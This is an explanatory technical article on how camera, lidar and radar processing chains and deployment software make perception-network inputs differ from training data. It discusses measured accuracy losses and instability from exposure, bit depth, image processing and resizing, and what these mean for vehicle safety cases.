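# From sensor to model: how the inputs of machine-learning components on vehicles and robots depart from their training data, and what this means for safety assurance

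## How sensor data becomes a model's input

Perception in a vehicle or robot turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, including where the road runs, which objects stand or move near it, and how far away they are. Emergency braking, lane keeping and every movement of an automated vehicle depend on it. Engineers now build most perception components from deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on labelled examples and adjusts the weights to make the outputs match the labels.

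Such a network takes in one array of numbers and puts out another. The input array is its only source of information about the street. The input path turns the physical scene into this array, and consists of the sensor, the processing inside it, the transmission of the readings and the software that prepares them. If engineers alter any part of this path, the network's outputs may change even though the network itself has not.

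### From a pedestrian to an array

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands at the kerb, 30 metres ahead of a car with a camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses).

Light from the coat passes through the camera's lens to the image sensor, which converts it into electrical signals. An analogue-to-digital converter turns these signals into numbers. *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of object detection on unprocessed camera data, describes the resulting RAW image. The image's values rise in proportion to the incoming light and cluster in a narrow band when the scene is dark. Each position on the sensor records only one colour, through a mosaic of filters with twice as many green filters as red or blue.

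An image signal processor (ISP), which may be a chip or software, produces the finished picture. In the conventional sequence described in *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025), the ISP first subtracts the black level, which is the sensor's reading without light. It replaces dead or noisy pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours, fills in the missing colours at each position (demosaicing) and reduces noise. It then multiplies the three colour values of each pixel by a 3×3 matrix to compensate for the sensor's colour response. Next, tone mapping applies a curve that compresses the scene's wide brightness range into the smaller range of a display. *FreqAdapt* (2026) adds rounding to 8 bits, which leaves 256 possible levels per colour, and lossy compression, such as JPEG, at the end of the sequence.

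Engineers designed these steps for human eyes, and some of them discard information. Noise reduction can remove fine detail, such as the edge of a dark coat, along with the noise, especially in dark areas. The finished picture also differs so much from the RAW image that a detector built for one does not work on the other without adaptation. According to Wang and colleagues, training existing detectors directly on RAW images usually gives worse results, partly because the detectors start from weights learned from finished images.

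Software on the vehicle's computer typically shrinks each camera image to the size the network expects and rescales its values, for example from 0–255 to 0–1. An image in the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public collection of driving data, measures 1,920 by 1,280 pixels. With three values per pixel, one for each colour, that makes about 7.4 million numbers. If the software halves each side, a pedestrian 80 pixels tall shrinks to 40, and each new pixel blends several old ones in proportions that depend on the resizing routine.

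The lidar measures the same pedestrian by emitting a laser pulse, which travels to the coat and back in about 200 nanoseconds. Half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, c, gives the distance. The detector receives a waveform, a signal that varies over time, and the lidar must identify the echoes in it. *End-to-End LiDAR optimization for 3D point cloud registration* (Katyan, Gardner and Lalonde, 2026) models this step as a threshold. If the peak of the waveform exceeds a noise level, the lidar reports a point, and otherwise it reports nothing. A dark coat may return echoes too weak to exceed this level, so that some of the pedestrian's points are missing from the data. The width W of the pulse limits how finely the sensor resolves distance, by the formula ΔR = cW/2. A pulse of 5 nanoseconds thus gives a resolution of 0.75 metres.

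The remaining points form a point cloud, a set of positions in space, each with an intensity value for the strength of the echo. *Survey and Systematization of 3D Object Detection Models and Methods* (2022) gives the output of the HDL-64E, then a common lidar, as 120,000 points per frame at ten frames per second. Many networks need a regular grid, so software converts the list of points into one. In the driving system that *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) examined, software used a detailed map to drop points outside the region of interest, sorted the rest into vertical columns and described each column by eight numbers. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020) states that projecting points into such grids loses part of the raw measurement, and describes keeping them in the lidar's own coordinates of distance and angle as preferable.

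Radar data go through even more processing before they reach a network. Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception*, describe how Fourier transforms turn the radio echoes into a map of distance and speed, and a threshold test then reduces the map to a few detections. In nuScenes, another public driving data set, a vehicle often yields fewer than ten radar points.

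At the end of each chain, the network outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The planning software works from that list.

### The same scene, a different array

The whole path fits into one formula:

x = p(s(w))

Here w is the world, including the pedestrian, the street, the light and the weather. The sensor s maps the world to readings, and the processing p maps those readings to the array x. The boundary between s and p is partly a convention. A lidar detects peaks in its signal inside its own housing, so a carmaker that buys the unit would count that step as part of s, although it is computation. If the carmaker fits a new camera s′ or installs new software p′, the network receives p′(s′(w)), which generally differs from x even though w is unchanged.

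*Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar notation, X = m_E(L), where X is the observed data, L is an underlying description of the scene, E is the conditions of measurement, and m_E is the mapping those conditions determine. E includes lighting and weather, which belong to w in x = p(s(w)), so the paper's "measurement shift" covers more than a change of sensor or software. Keeping lighting and weather in w has a practical advantage, because it separates them from s and p, which the manufacturer chooses.

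*Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to isolating s, and so to showing how much x can change while w stays fixed. Yuan and colleagues mounted 20 printed photographs, one at a time, on a board in a dark room, with the camera and lamp in fixed positions. At each of five lamp intensities, they took three pictures with automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings, one for each combination of three light sensitivities, three apertures and three shutter speeds. Twelve configurations of image classifiers then assigned each picture to one of 200 classes. In the reference set-up, the classifiers averaged 31.18% correct over the manual settings and 53.89% with automatic exposure. When Yuan and colleagues picked the best manual setting afterwards for each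 image and model, accuracy rose to 79.17%. Zooming in on the same prints, from a focal length of 28 mm to 70 mm, raised the automatic-exposure result to 60.94%.

The 79.17% is an upper limit that partly reflects luck, because a model with 27 attempts at a picture has 27 chances to hit the right class. The average over manual settings is probably too low, since a fixed grid will include some settings that suit the light badly and that no working car camera would choose. The sample is also small, and the models classified single images rather than finding pedestrians in a street. Still, the strongest model in the test, a large version of DINOv2, also fell from 89% under automatic exposure to an average of 52.41% over the manual settings, so the effect is not confined to old or weak networks.

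Lidar settings affect point clouds in a similar way. In simulations by Katyan and colleagues, high laser power and gain with a low noise threshold produced a dense but noisy cloud, while low power with a high threshold produced a sparse and clean one. One scene can therefore produce two very different inputs. The simulations tested the alignment of pairs of point clouds, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often a detector would miss pedestrians.

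### The training domain and the two distributions

A changed array matters only if the network was not trained on arrays like it. The training domain is the range of input arrays the network was trained on, together with their statistics. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods for AI safety, quotes a formal definition of a domain as a space of possible inputs together with a probability distribution P(X) over them. It also states the classical assumption of machine learning, that training and test data come from the same distribution and that the model will operate under the same conditions.

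Training minimises the average error on n examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the network, yᵢ is the correct label for the input xᵢ and ℓ measures how wrong the output is. If the training and test examples are all independent draws from a distribution P, the same average on fresh test examples estimates the expected error on further inputs from P. On inputs from another distribution Q, the error may be about the same or far higher, and which of these holds cannot be determined from the test score.

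Houben and colleagues call samples out-of-distribution if they are not representative of the training data. Image classifiers often assign high confidence to such samples, so a network's own confidence score is an unreliable way to detect them, and engineers have developed separate monitors to flag them.

Safety engineers usually describe operating conditions in terms of the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work, such as urban roads in daylight and dry weather at speeds below 50 km/h. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of safety problems by engineers at Bosch, distinguishes two distributions that are easily confused. The ODD distribution describes, in human-readable terms, how often roads, weather, traffic participants and other properties of the world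 occur. The sensor data distribution describes how often each possible array of pixels or set of points occurs, given that world and a particular sensor. Two sensors on the same car therefore have different sensor data distributions even though they share an ODD distribution.

In the formula, the ODD distribution governs w, and the sensor and its processing turn it into a distribution over x. Replacing the camera therefore shifts the distribution over x, while the ODD description remains true. Engineers cannot close this gap by writing the ODD in finer detail. Abrecht and colleagues argue that a complete specification is impossible because the combinations at the pixel level are practically infinite. The ODD can guide where and when to collect data, but the data must supply the low-level detail that the ODD leaves out. Pandharipande and colleagues point out that an input outside the training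 distribution may still lie inside the ODD. For example, the pedestrian at the kerb, on a dry road in daylight, is inside the ODD whichever camera is used.

### Domain mismatch and its two effects

Inputs can differ from training data for more than one reason, and the literature does not always use separate terms for them. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), "covariate shift" means that inputs have new characteristics but their meaning stays within what the training data contained. The term covers a failing sensor as well as snow or fog. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transfer Learning for Intelligent Vehicle Perception*, distinguish more sharply between sensor difference and data difference. Their examples of sensor difference are camera angle, placement and resolution, and for lidar the number of laser beams, the manufacturer and the mounting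 position.

Abrecht and colleagues sort shifts by origin. One kind is change over time, as when electric scooters appear in traffic and a detector whose training data had none generally classes their riders as pedestrians. Another is domain mismatch, which arises from how people capture, process and supply data. Their examples are recordings from different cameras, different normalisation of the values, and synthetic images. They also apply the term to differences in content, such as data from another region, but only the mismatch that comes from s and p is relevant to the input path. Sensor ageing fits their scheme poorly, because they class it as change over time although an ageing lens alters s and leaves w unchanged.

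A method that detects drift may work for both kinds of shift, but the distinction matters for what a manufacturer can do about them. The manufacturer chooses the camera, firmware and resizing routine, but has no control over changes in the world outside the system.

A network can learn the wrong features from mismatched training data. Eastwood and colleagues divide a network into a feature extractor, which condenses the array into a smaller set of numbers, and a classifier, which decides from those numbers. Good features capture what matters about the scene and do not vary with the measuring conditions. If every training image comes through one kind of camera, nothing in training penalises features that depend on that camera, and a new camera may then produce different features from the same pedestrian. In milder cases the original features remain useful, and engineers can restore them by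 adjusting the extractor. In other cases the network needs new features. Eastwood and colleagues cite a synthetic data set in which the class "person" contained only two artificial people, rendered from various viewpoints. Networks trained on it learned peculiarities of those two figures that do not help them recognise real people.

Mismatch in the test data causes a different problem, because it makes the estimate of performance in the field wrong. Suppose a company trains and tests a detector on recordings from camera A but sells the car with camera B. The test score may be excellent, but it only measures how well the detector works with camera A. If the company had tested with camera B, the weakness would have shown up as a low score. Abrecht and colleagues add that this error goes unnoticed unless someone explicitly analyses the network on data from the target conditions.

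In their experiment with printed photographs, Yuan and colleagues compared automatic exposure with Lens, a method that selects camera settings by the classifier's confidence. On the published benchmark for Lens, Lens scored 49.03% and automatic exposure scored 28.43%. When Yuan and colleagues reconstructed the set-up with the same 20 source images, Lens scored 52.33% and automatic exposure scored 53.89%. A developer who had only the published benchmark would have expected Lens to bring a gain of more than 20 points, which did not appear in the second laboratory. Yuan and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they suggest print quality, the area that the camera metered, the lighting and the camera model as possible causes.

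Variety in the sensors can also be useful. Abrecht and colleagues point out that training recordings from several sensor types or mounting positions can act as a natural form of data augmentation, the practice of deliberately varying training data, and that such recordings can also be used to test robustness. This requires engineers to know which sensor type and mounting position each recording came from.

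### Scores for detectors, and what they leave out

Most measurements of mismatch are detector scores. These are based on intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes divided by the total area they cover. If a pedestrian's labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a predicted box inside it that is just as tall but only 30 pixels wide has an IoU of 3,000/4,000, or 0.75. A benchmark counts a prediction as correct if its IoU exceeds a threshold. Liu and colleagues report that the Waymo data set uses three-dimensional boxes, with thresholds of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for other objects.

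Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. If the detector also reports boxes with lower confidence, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, a number between 0 and 1. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

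These scores do not measure safety. Pandharipande and colleagues note that standard scores give distant and near pedestrians the same weight, and that a more dangerous box can have a better IoU. The 30-pixel prediction above leaves a quarter of the pedestrian outside the box, in space that the planner may treat as free. A 70-pixel-wide box that covers the whole person has a lower IoU, 0.57.

Detector scores supply much of the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A test result supports a claim about performance on the road only if the input arrays in the test resemble those that the vehicle's own sensors and software produce on the road.

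## Cameras and the processing inside them

A new camera or new firmware can destroy information that the old one kept. If the exposure is so short that a pedestrian's dark coat vanishes in the sensor noise, retraining will not help the detector find it. Other changes keep the information but encode it in different pixel values, as when a new tone curve brightens every shadow. A detector trained on the brighter images may work well on them even though the old detector fails. Researchers can distinguish these cases by training and testing a detector on one camera setting, then testing it on images from another.

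### What each stage does to the numbers

A lens spreads each point of light over a small spot. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2019) simulates a lens whose spot is about 1.5 micrometres wide. This blur hardly affects images taken with 6-micrometre pixels, but with 1.5-micrometre pixels, some of the light spills into neighbouring pixels. Lenses also differ in sharpness and distortion, and their focal length determines how large a pedestrian at a given distance appears in the image.

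The colour filter determines which wavelengths of light each pixel measures. Besides the usual mosaic of red, green and blue, automotive sensors come with one red and three clear positions (RCCC) or with no filter. Clear positions admit more light and give higher values. Two sensors with the same mosaic may use different dyes, so the same tail light produces a different ratio of red to green in each.

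Doubling the exposure time doubles each pixel's raw value until the pixel saturates, and all brighter surfaces then get the same value. A longer exposure also blurs moving objects. A control algorithm in the firmware usually sets the exposure, and the part of the image this algorithm measures may differ between firmware versions. If it measures the whole image, a bright sky can make it choose an exposure too short for a car in the shade.

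Bit depth determines how many levels the converter can record. Suppose the coat fills 3% of a pixel's range and the wall behind it 4%. A 10-bit converter, with levels from 0 to 1,023, records them as 31 and 41. An 8-bit converter, with levels from 0 to 255, records them as 8 and 10, and noise of a level or two can hide the edge between the coat and the wall.

Demosaicking estimates two of the three colour values at every pixel from neighbouring pixels. Cameras use different formulas for this, and the results differ most at edges and in fine patterns. *FreqAdapt* reports that demosaicking can produce false colours and blur in these areas. Noise reduction averages neighbouring values, and the firmware sets its strength. Many ISPs then sharpen the picture, which can amplify the remaining noise and create haloes around edges.

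For white balance, the ISP estimates the colour of the light and multiplies the colour channels by gains that should make grey surfaces look grey. If one camera multiplies red by 2.0 and another by 1.6, a raw value of 60 becomes 120 in one picture and 96 in the other. The tone curve changes the numbers more. Many tone curves resemble a power function, y = x^γ, with x between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the coat stays at level 8 of 255. With γ = 0.3, the coat rises to 89 and the wall to 97, if the ISP applies the curve before it rounds to 8 bits.

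The last step is compression. JPEG divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Coarser rounding makes the file smaller and mostly removes fine detail.

Buyers cannot always tell from a product's name how its camera processes images. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that phones sold as the same model can contain different image signal processors (ISPs), and that newer ISPs adapt their processing to the scene.

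### One change at a time in simulated cameras

Public driving recordings cannot show which stage matters most, because the cameras used to make them differ in many respects at once. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, therefore simulated the cameras. They computed the light from about 4,000 virtual city scenes and passed it through a model of an automotive image sensor, varying one property at a time. For each version, they trained a detector (Mask R-CNN) from scratch on 3,000 images and measured its AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Repeated training runs gave AP values within about 0.01 of each other. They did not report results for pedestrians because the virtual people looked less convincing than the cars.

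| Setting A / setting B | Train A, test A | Train B, test B | Train A, test B | Train B, test A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No colour filter / red-green-blue mosaic (10-bit raw) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 8-bit / 10-bit, no colour filter | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 8-bit / 10-bit, raw colour mosaic | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 10-bit / 16-bit, raw colour mosaic | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
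| Exposure set by image centre / by whole image | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The colour filter did not affect car detection, though it might affect traffic light detection. The exposure algorithm mattered because it lost information. A detector trained on whole-image exposures reached 0.77 on the better-exposed pictures, so its training was adequate, but both detectors dropped to 0.71 on pictures that were too dark.

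Changing the bit depth had a different effect. Detectors trained on 10-bit and 16-bit images performed equally well on images of their own bit depth, but each lost 0.07 to 0.10 on the other's. The information was present, but its encoding differed from the training data. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network uses the number of levels as a signal. Part of the loss may come from scale, because full brightness is 255 in 8 bits and 1,023 in 10 bits. If the software passes on the integers unscaled, the network receives values about four times as large from a 10-bit image as from an 8-bit one, which a single division would correct.

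Demosaicking raised the score for 8-bit colour mosaics from 0.38 to 0.80. Since demosaicking only recombines existing values, the information about the cars must already have been in the 8-bit data, but in a form this network could not learn from. At 10 and 16 bits, demosaicking brought no significant gain.

Tone curves also caused a mismatch without much loss of information. Detectors did about equally well across a range of exponents as long as training and test used the same one. Exponents of 0.2 and 0.3 were interchangeable, but a detector trained at 0.3 did poorly at 0.1 or at 1. Detectors trained on images from large pixels also did well with pixels half the size, but those trained on small pixels did poorly with larger ones.

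In their camera-design study, Liu and colleagues measured such losses by the distance at which AP falls to 0.5. This distance ranged from 55 to 110 metres depending on pixel size. In dim light, the best of three exposure times gave about 130 metres, while a poorly chosen one gave 35 metres or less. A car at 100 km/h covers 130 metres in 4.7 seconds and 35 metres in 1.3 seconds. Exposure time mattered less in bright light, where the best setting gave 140 metres and the others gave 125 and 100 metres. The networks had been trained on images from the camera settings under test, so these losses come from information the camera did not record.

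### Real data sets differ in more than their cameras

Liu and colleagues also trained the same detector on real images from KITTI, BDD and Cityscapes, three public collections of street recordings, again with 3,000 images from each. KITTI and Cityscapes each used one type of camera, while BDD used many. The table gives the AP for cars after training on each of these sets and on the simulated images.

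| Tested on | Trained on KITTI | Trained on BDD | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| BDD | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Cityscapes | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The KITTI detector's fall from 0.90 to 0.25 probably reflects differences in labelling as well as the change of sensor. KITTI's annotators labelled a car only if its box was at least 25 pixels tall, so the detector learns to treat smaller cars as background. BDD's labels include these cars, so each one the detector ignores counts as a miss. The same rule makes KITTI's own test easier. Labelling rules can strongly affect scores even when the camera stays the same. In the camera-design study, scores rose when Liu and colleagues stopped labelling cars too small or too hidden for a person to recognise, which removed 24% of the cars but only 0.14% of the labelled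 pixels.

Labelling is only part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues sorted the cars in their simulated images by distance and found that detectors trained on other data sets did worse at every distance, including on near cars that any labelling rule would include.

Scene content is another confound. Within BDD, a detector trained on city streets scored 0.69 there and 0.66 on highways, while one trained on highways scored 0.68 on highways and 0.67 in the city. Detectors trained on daytime scenes did poorly at night, and vice versa. The comparison between data sets used only daytime street scenes, so neither road type nor darkness can account for much of the differences in the table. The data sets still differed in their cities, cars and camera height.

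BDD and Cityscapes are a fairer comparison, since both label small cars and both detectors score about 0.70 on their own data. The detector trained on BDD scores 0.66 on Cityscapes, but the one trained on Cityscapes scores only 0.42 on BDD. Liu and colleagues suggest that the variety of BDD's cameras explains the asymmetry. BDD's streets may also be more varied, and the table does not distinguish between these explanations. A detector trained on the simulated images did slightly better on BDD than the one trained on Cityscapes, so real images are not always the better substitute.

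These results date from 2019 and cover one detector trained on small training sets. They identify stages at which a mismatch can arise, but the losses may differ in size for a detector trained today on millions of images from a mixed fleet.

### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Changing the camera can change a model's individual predictions while having little effect on its average accuracy. Cidon and colleagues displayed pictures of bottles, bags and backpacks on a computer screen in a darkened room and photographed them with five mounted phones from five angles, taking 68,125 photos in total. They then classified every photo with MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, using the same weights throughout. Its accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone, but for about 15% of the pictures, it was right on at least one phone and wrong on at least one other.

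Cidon and colleagues call this share the instability. Pictures that the model gets wrong on all devices do not count towards it, since it is hard to say which wrong answer is worse. Take 100 scenes and two cameras, A and B. The model is right on both cameras in 52 scenes, only on A in 8, only on B in 8, and on neither in 32. Its accuracy is 60% on each camera, but its instability is 16%. For two cameras in general,

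I = a_A + a_B − 2b,

where a_A and a_B are the accuracies and b is the share of scenes that the model gets right on both. With both accuracies at 60%, b can lie anywhere between 20% and 60%, so the instability can be anything from 0 to 80%. A company that tested only with camera A would know of 60 scenes that its model handles. In the example, 8 of those 60 would fail after the switch to camera B, and nothing in the two accuracy figures would indicate it.

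Instability can only stay the same or rise as devices are added, because each device adds another prediction that may differ from the others. A figure for five phones is therefore not directly comparable with one for two.

To find the causes, Cidon and colleagues took raw photos from an iPhone and a Samsung, the two phones that offered them, and varied one step of the processing. No phone gives access to its complete ISP, so they substituted two computer programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop. Converting the same raw photos with each program gave accuracies of 54.75% and 49.96% and an instability of 14.11%. The difference in accuracy implies an instability of at least 4.79%, and the rest comes from disagreements that cancel out in the average accuracies.

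Compression had a smaller effect. Accuracy ranged from 54.0% to 54.5% across three JPEG quality levels, with an instability of 7.6%, and from 53.9% to 55.2% across four file formats, with an instability of 9.66%. The phones' processors had almost no effect, apart from a small difference in how they decoded JPEG files.

Most unstable photos were borderline cases in which the model had low confidence on every phone. Sometimes noise alone caused the instability. For example, the model labelled two photos of a water bottle, taken about a second apart by one untouched phone, as "water bottle" and "bubble". But in a noticeable group of photos, the model was very confident with one phone and unsure with the other, so flagging low-confidence predictions would not catch all such errors on both devices.

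Cidon and colleagues then tried to train the instability away. They gave the network pairs of images, x and x′, and minimised

L = L₀(x) + α‖f(x) − f(x′)‖,

where L₀ is the usual classification error, f is the vector of features just before the final decision, and α sets how much weight the second term has. The second term penalises the network for representing the two images differently. Ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photos left an instability of 7.22% between the Samsung and the iPhone. With the matching iPhone photo as x′, it fell to 3.91%, and with only ten iPhone photos per class to 4.22%. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of about 75%, presumably relative to the model before any fine-tuning. Against ordinary fine-tuning the reduction is 46%.

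A less impressive result may be the most useful to a manufacturer, because whoever trains a model seldom knows every camera that will later supply its images. Random changes to hue, contrast, brightness, saturation and JPEG quality, combined with a different penalty term, reduced the instability to 4.52% without any iPhone photos. However, the test covered only five classes of household objects and one new phone, and these conditions are very different from those on a street.

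### Setting the camera to suit the model

All of these measures start from the picture the camera delivers. That may be too late to correct exposure, because later processing cannot restore light that the sensor did not record. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, measured how much exposure matters. Their collection, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs of 2,000 pictures shown on a screen in a dark room. They varied the camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture, and switched the ceiling lamps on and off.

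ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from the 2010s, correctly classified 86.3% of the original pictures, but only 32.2% of photographs taken with automatic exposure and 80.1% of those taken with the best manual setting. Larger models trained on more data lose much less accuracy. The largest in the test, a version of DINOv2 with 1.1 billion parameters, fell from 94.7% to 84.3% with automatic exposure.

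The usual remedy of training on digitally distorted images did not help on ImageNet-ES. Two advanced distortion methods raised ResNet-50's score on artificially corrupted images from 51.0% to 57.4%, but its ImageNet-ES score fell from 49.6% to 49.1%. Fine-tuning on real photographs taken with varied settings raised the ImageNet-ES score to 55.8%.

Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, went a step further and let the model choose the camera setting. Their method, Lens, photographs a scene with several settings, runs the model on every picture and keeps the one with the highest confidence:

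ê = arg maxₑ max_c P(c | xₑ),

where xₑ is the picture taken with setting e and P(c | xₑ) is the probability the model assigns to class c. Averaged over twelve models, accuracy on ImageNet-ES rose from 59.8% with automatic exposure to 85.6%. On ImageNet-ES Diverse, a new collection of 192,000 photographs of objects that do not emit light, it rose from 34.2% to 59.8%. The chosen pictures often look too dark or too bright to a person, which suggests that automatic exposure, designed for human viewers, may be the wrong standard for a detector.

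Most of Lens's improvement on the Diverse collection did not require adapting to each scene, because a single fixed setting, picked with hindsight for all scenes and models, reached 58.3%. For three of the twelve models, that fixed setting scored slightly higher than Lens. With EfficientNet-B3, a small classifier, it reached 57.2%, against 55.7% for Lens. Another reason for caution is that Lens relies on the model's confidence, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated model can be confident in a wrong answer.

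Capture time is also a problem for vehicles. Taking all 27 pictures requires 2.41 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres, far enough to pass a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead. If Lens uses only settings with short shutter times, it needs 0.16 seconds, or about 2 metres of travel. For one small model, this restriction did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet-ES, but on the Diverse collection it lowered accuracy from 39.6% to 31.4%, compared with 19.9% for automatic exposure.

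Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, replaced confidence with a direct comparison to the training data. Their method, MVP, computes the mean and variance of a picture's features in each layer of the network and compares them with the values for ordinary training images. It keeps the camera settings whose pictures come closest, makes several altered copies of each picture, discards those on which the model is uncertain, and combines the predictions on the rest by voting. For CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, accuracy on ImageNet-ES was 48.98% with automatic exposure, 82.45% with Lens and 87.85% with MVP. On the Diverse collection, the figures were 37.65%, 61.13% and 67.28%. Part of MVP's advantage probably comes from the voting, since Lens uses one picture for its prediction.

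Im and colleagues also digitally adjusted the brightness and colour of the automatically exposed pictures. This did not improve the results and in several cases made them worse, as one would expect if the camera had not captured the necessary information. They recommend MVP for static scenes such as surveillance and inspection. For moving vehicles, a more realistic use of the idea would be to tune the camera's exposure algorithm in advance to improve detection scores, and then keep it fixed.

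### Detection on raw images

Another way to bypass the ISP is to give the detector raw sensor values. Whether this improves detection depends on how the detector was trained. Wang and colleagues attribute the disadvantage of plain raw input partly to the detector's starting weights. *FreqAdapt* trained all its detectors from scratch and found no such disadvantage. On five test sets, many with night scenes or bad weather, plain raw and ISP-processed images gave mAP values within 0.3 points of each other on a 100-point scale. The 2019 experiments with simulated cameras, which also trained detectors from scratch, had likewise found little difference between the two for 10-bit data.

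Raw data became clearly better only with a learned stage in front of the detector. The module in *FreqAdapt* splits the image into frequencies and adjusts brightness, colour and edges there, by amounts it predicts for each image. It adds about 19,000 parameters and gained 1.5 to 3.7 points over plain raw input. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* describes a stage that computes a gain for each colour channel from its mean and variance, then divides the image into regions and applies a separate power curve to each region. Both stages are in effect ISPs, trained together with the detector to process images for its use rather than for a human viewer.

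Wang and colleagues object that learned ISPs of this kind still imitate steps designed for human eyes, although nobody has shown that these steps are best for a machine. Their method replaces the detector's first layer. It estimates how bright each region is and treats green separately from red and blue, because green pixels keep more detail in the dark but saturate earlier in bright light.

For a manufacturer, the main benefit of these designs may be control over the image processing. Because the learned stage is part of the model, a camera supplier can no longer change the tone curve or the compression without the manufacturer's knowledge. But the raw values still depend on the sensor's black level, filter dyes, bit depth, pixel size and noise, and on the exposure. A conventional ISP compensates for some of these differences, such as those in black level and colour response. Without it,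 the detector or its learned stage must handle them.

The available evidence suggests that using raw input trades dependence on the ISP for dependence on the sensor. Cidon and colleagues converted raw photos from the iPhone and the Samsung with the same program, which should have removed every difference between the two ISPs. Instability fell by only 11.5% of its previous value. Some of the remaining instability probably came from random noise, and some from processing that the phones had already applied to their supposedly raw files. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a detector that took raw input coped with a new colour filter but not with a new bit depth.

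The cross-sensor gap is hard to examine because many data sets used for raw detection each come from a single camera. PASCAL RAW consists of 12-bit images from a Nikon D3200, LOD comes from a Canon EOS 5D Mark IV, and ROD contains 24-bit images from a Sony IMX490. *FreqAdapt* reports gains on both a Nikon and a Sony collection and presents them as evidence of generalisation across cameras. These gains show that the module works with either camera, but measuring the cross-sensor gap would require running a detector trained on the Nikon images on the Sony images.

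A manufacturer that replaces the sensor might hope to retrain only the small front stage and keep the detector. An experiment in *FreqAdapt* gives a rough idea of how much accuracy this could lose. On the Sony collection, the front-stage module reached 18.6 mAP with a frozen detector that had been trained on finished images, and 27.6 mAP with a detector of the same type trained together with the module. The loss after an ordinary change of sensor may well be smaller, because going from finished to raw images is probably a bigger step than going from one raw sensor to another, and the frozen detector had also never trained on the collection's night scenes.

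## Decoding, resizing and number formats in deployed software

Software has to decode each camera image, shrink it and convert its values before the network can use it. This software usually exists in two versions. Researchers write one in Python for training on large graphics processors, and other engineers write the second for the vehicle's computer, often with the chip maker's libraries. In the formula x = p(s(w)), the processing p may therefore differ between training and the vehicle even when the sensor readings s(w) are identical.

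### Why the two versions differ

Much of the difference comes from the need for speed. Panda (2026), in *Accelerating Data Preprocessing for Efficient Vision Model Inference on Jetson Edge Device*, reports that JPEG decoding takes up a major part of the preparation time on Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers common in robots. Moving the decoding to a dedicated circuit gave a speed-up of up to 30.02% for large images.

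A hardware decoder may not produce the same pixels as the library that decoded the training images. Li, Dakkak and colleagues (2019) point out in *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* that the JPEG standard does not require decoders to produce identical output. A JPEG file stores brightness and two colour values. To recover red, the Pillow library adds 1.402 times one colour value to the brightness, while OpenCV, another common library, uses 1.403. This changes the red value by less than 0.13, which can shift the rounded value by at most one level. Larger differences can arise when the decoder reconstructs each block of pixels by adding up wave patterns. According to Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) in *SysNoise*, some libraries use a faster calculation for this step that may reduce image quality.

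Many hardware decoders also output pictures in NV12, a YUV format that stores brightness (Y) for every pixel but colour (U and V) only once per block of four. This takes 12 bits per pixel instead of 24. The formula for converting the picture to red, green and blue differs between broadcast video and JPEG, so the software needs to use the right one. A grey pixel stored with Y = 40 stays at 40 under the JPEG formula but becomes 28 under the video formula.

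Resizing allows even more variation. For example, four neighbouring pixels with values 0, 200, 0 and 0, where the bright one belongs to a thin pole, can be reduced to one pixel in several ways. Averaging over the area gives 50. Simple bilinear interpolation averages only the two pixels nearest the new pixel's centre and gives 100. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies one of those two, so it gives either 200 or 0. The same method can also give different results in different libraries, because Pillow's bilinear routine averages over a wider area when it shrinks a picture and OpenCV's does not.

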